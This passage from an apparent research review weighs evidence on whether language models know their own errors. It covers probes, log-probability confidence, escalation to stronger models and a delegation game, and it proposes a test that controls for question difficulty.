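Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself. This shared predictor judged Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. The shared predictor had about eight times as many training examples, which may explain its higher score. It also did slightly better on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, than a predictor trained on that model (0.876 against 0.853).

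The shared predictor also improved decisions about when to abstain. At a 5% error rate, it allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own probabilities and 10.8% more than a predictor trained on Llama's record alone. It would rightly score higher on a downstream test, but that would not be evidence of Llama's self-knowledge.

Such comparisons are difficult partly because models tend to get the same questions right, so a predictor built on one model can do well on another by tracking the first model's chances of being right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) addressed this by testing on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as each read the question, then compared a model's own probe with the best probe from another model.

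Across all TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions, a model's own probe ranged from 0.012 worse to 0.021 better in AUROC. On the questions where the models disagreed, it was better in every case, by 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as expected if it came from the model recalling facts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model's own probe was slightly worse even where the models disagreed.

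This is the best evidence here for knowledge specific to a model, but the effect is small. The published differences imply that, on the factual questions where models disagreed, a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.57 averaged over layers and about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer.

The choice of questions may also put the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If that probe partly tracks whether its own model will be right, that part of its signal favors the wrong prediction on every question that only one of the models answers correctly. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone would weaken both probes equally, but that does not answer this objection. The gap between the probes still implies that at least one model's activations contain information specific to that model, but it doesn't show how much better a model's own probe would be than a neutral predictor.

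Studies that test self-knowledge of behaviour, rather than of correctness, disagree. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did (0.35 against 0.24). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own choices helped predict its behaviour more than explanations written by models from other families did.

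Human ratings of difficulty can't adequately replace comparisons between models. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes could read both the human rating and the model's own success rate from its activations. The probes' estimates of success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human ratings did. But a problem that is easy for people and hard for one language model may be hard for most language models, and the study did not compare these probes with probes on another model.

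Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same probes to choose among five model configurations on MATH. The system matched the 92% accuracy of the best configuration at about 70% lower cost. This is evidence that the scores are useful, but not that a model needs access to its own activations to produce them.

### Confidence on new data

A score that comes from the model's own answer may have an advantage when the questions change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) compared several scores for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The baseline was a classifier trained to predict which questions the small model would get right. It was trained on embeddings (numerical representations) of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder, ten-option version of MMLU. The other scores, which needed no training, included the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the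 probability of "yes" when the model was asked, before answering, whether it was confident. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Score | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer log-probability | 0.681 | 0.782 |
| Yes or no, before answering | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| Classifier trained on MMLU-Pro questions | 0.662 | 0.546 |

On MMLU-Pro, log-probability was clearly better than the classifier for only one of the three models. On TriviaQA, log-probability's AUROC was 0.717 to 0.833, while the trained baselines fell to 0.512 to 0.564. Log-probability has the advantage of using the finished answer, which the classifier never sees. But the yes-or-no score, like the classifier, comes before the answer, and it also held up on TriviaQA.

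According to Nguyen, the result arises because the classifier learns about the questions, while log-probability measures the model's own generation. That is a good reason to prefer log-probability when an operator has no labelled data or expects the questions to change, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The classifier had never seen a TriviaQA question, so its failure shows that it had learned patterns peculiar to MMLU-Pro. A classifier trained on TriviaQA might have done much better, as Seo and colleagues' small encoder did on the datasets it was trained for. Log-probability could also be low because the question is hard for every model. Comparing it with the log-probability of another model's answer would test this, but Nguyen does not report that comparison.

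The same data show signs of difficulty shared across models. A classifier trained on Qwen's results predicted Llama's and Mistral's results with an AUROC of 0.663 to 0.675, about as well as classifiers trained on those models' own results.

Nguyen also used log-probability to decide which MMLU-Pro questions to escalate from small models to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small models averaged 35.8% accuracy and Sonnet 78.7%. Escalating the 40% of questions on which the small models were least confident gave 55.8% accuracy, compared with an expected 53.0% for a random 40%. At an 80% escalation rate, the gain over random was 4.0 points. The experiment has no matching results for the classifier, so it can't establish which score is better for deciding when to escalate.

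### Controlling for difficulty in a decision test

A downstream test can control for difficulty too. In the Delegate Game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model decides whether to answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen, with the aim of maximising the team's score. Ackerman checked whether the model chose to answer the questions it had answered correctly in an earlier test, after accounting for subject, question length and, for some datasets, human difficulty ratings.

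Many of the 17 models' decisions tracked their own earlier results to some extent, but the partial correlation was never above 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. The visible features of the questions often predicted the decisions just as well. Several models also used those features wrongly, passing on more questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them.

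Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than the better of its two members, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the four question sets. The other models' failures are hard to interpret because most OpenAI models were reluctant to delegate even to a strong teammate, which lowers the team's score whatever the model knows about itself. Tests that measure self-knowledge through decisions generally have this weakness, and controlling for difficulty doesn't remove it.

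### A test that would separate self-knowledge from difficulty

None of these experiments combines a strong control for difficulty, a comparison with another model and a working gate. A test that did so could follow five steps:

1. Researchers choose at least six models of similar accuracy that learned from different data. One is the target, one is its peer, and the rest are reference models. Each answers several thousand factual questions ten times, so that one lucky answer doesn't count as knowledge.
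2. They group the questions by subject, format and how often the reference models were right. In each group, they keep equal numbers of questions that the target usually gets right and usually gets wrong. The peer's results play no part in the selection, which avoids the possible bias in the disagreement test of Ashuach and colleagues.
3. They predict the target's errors within each group in three ways: with the target's own score, with a classifier that sees only the question, and with the same kind of score from the peer. Any training uses the same labelled questions, and all three predictions come before the answer.
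4. They swap the target and the peer. If each model is better at predicting its own errors, both have some self-knowledge. If one is better at predicting both models' errors, it is simply the better judge, as Qwen was when it could see the answers.
5. They put each score into the same gate, with the same helper and the same number of questions sent for help.

The question-only classifier could still beat chance within a group, for example by learning that the target answers questions about rivers well. The target's own score has to beat this classifier, because an operator can find such patterns in past results.

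Suppose the target gets 50 of 100 matched questions right, and the helper has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. If the question-only classifier can't separate the target's right answers from its wrong ones, sending the helper 20 questions chosen by the classifier raises accuracy to 56% on average, the same as choosing at random. If the target's own score is used instead, and 15 of the 20 questions it selects are ones the target would get wrong, accuracy rises to 61% on average. Self-knowledge therefore adds 5 points for this gate. If the target's score does better in the third step but adds nothing in the fifth, the model has self-knowledge that this gate can't use, perhaps because the helper fails on the same questions.

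The test would need a lot of data. With 1,600 matched questions, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.014, and the advantages Ashuach and colleagues found were only 0.015 to 0.034. Matching on difficulty also discards every case where a model correctly doubts itself about something most models get wrong, so a negative result would not prove that the model lacks self-knowledge.

A positive result could still make little practical difference. Pairs of models in that study disagreed on only about a fifth of factual questions. If matched questions made up a fifth of an operator's traffic and self-knowledge added nothing on the rest, the 5 points in the example would shrink to 1.
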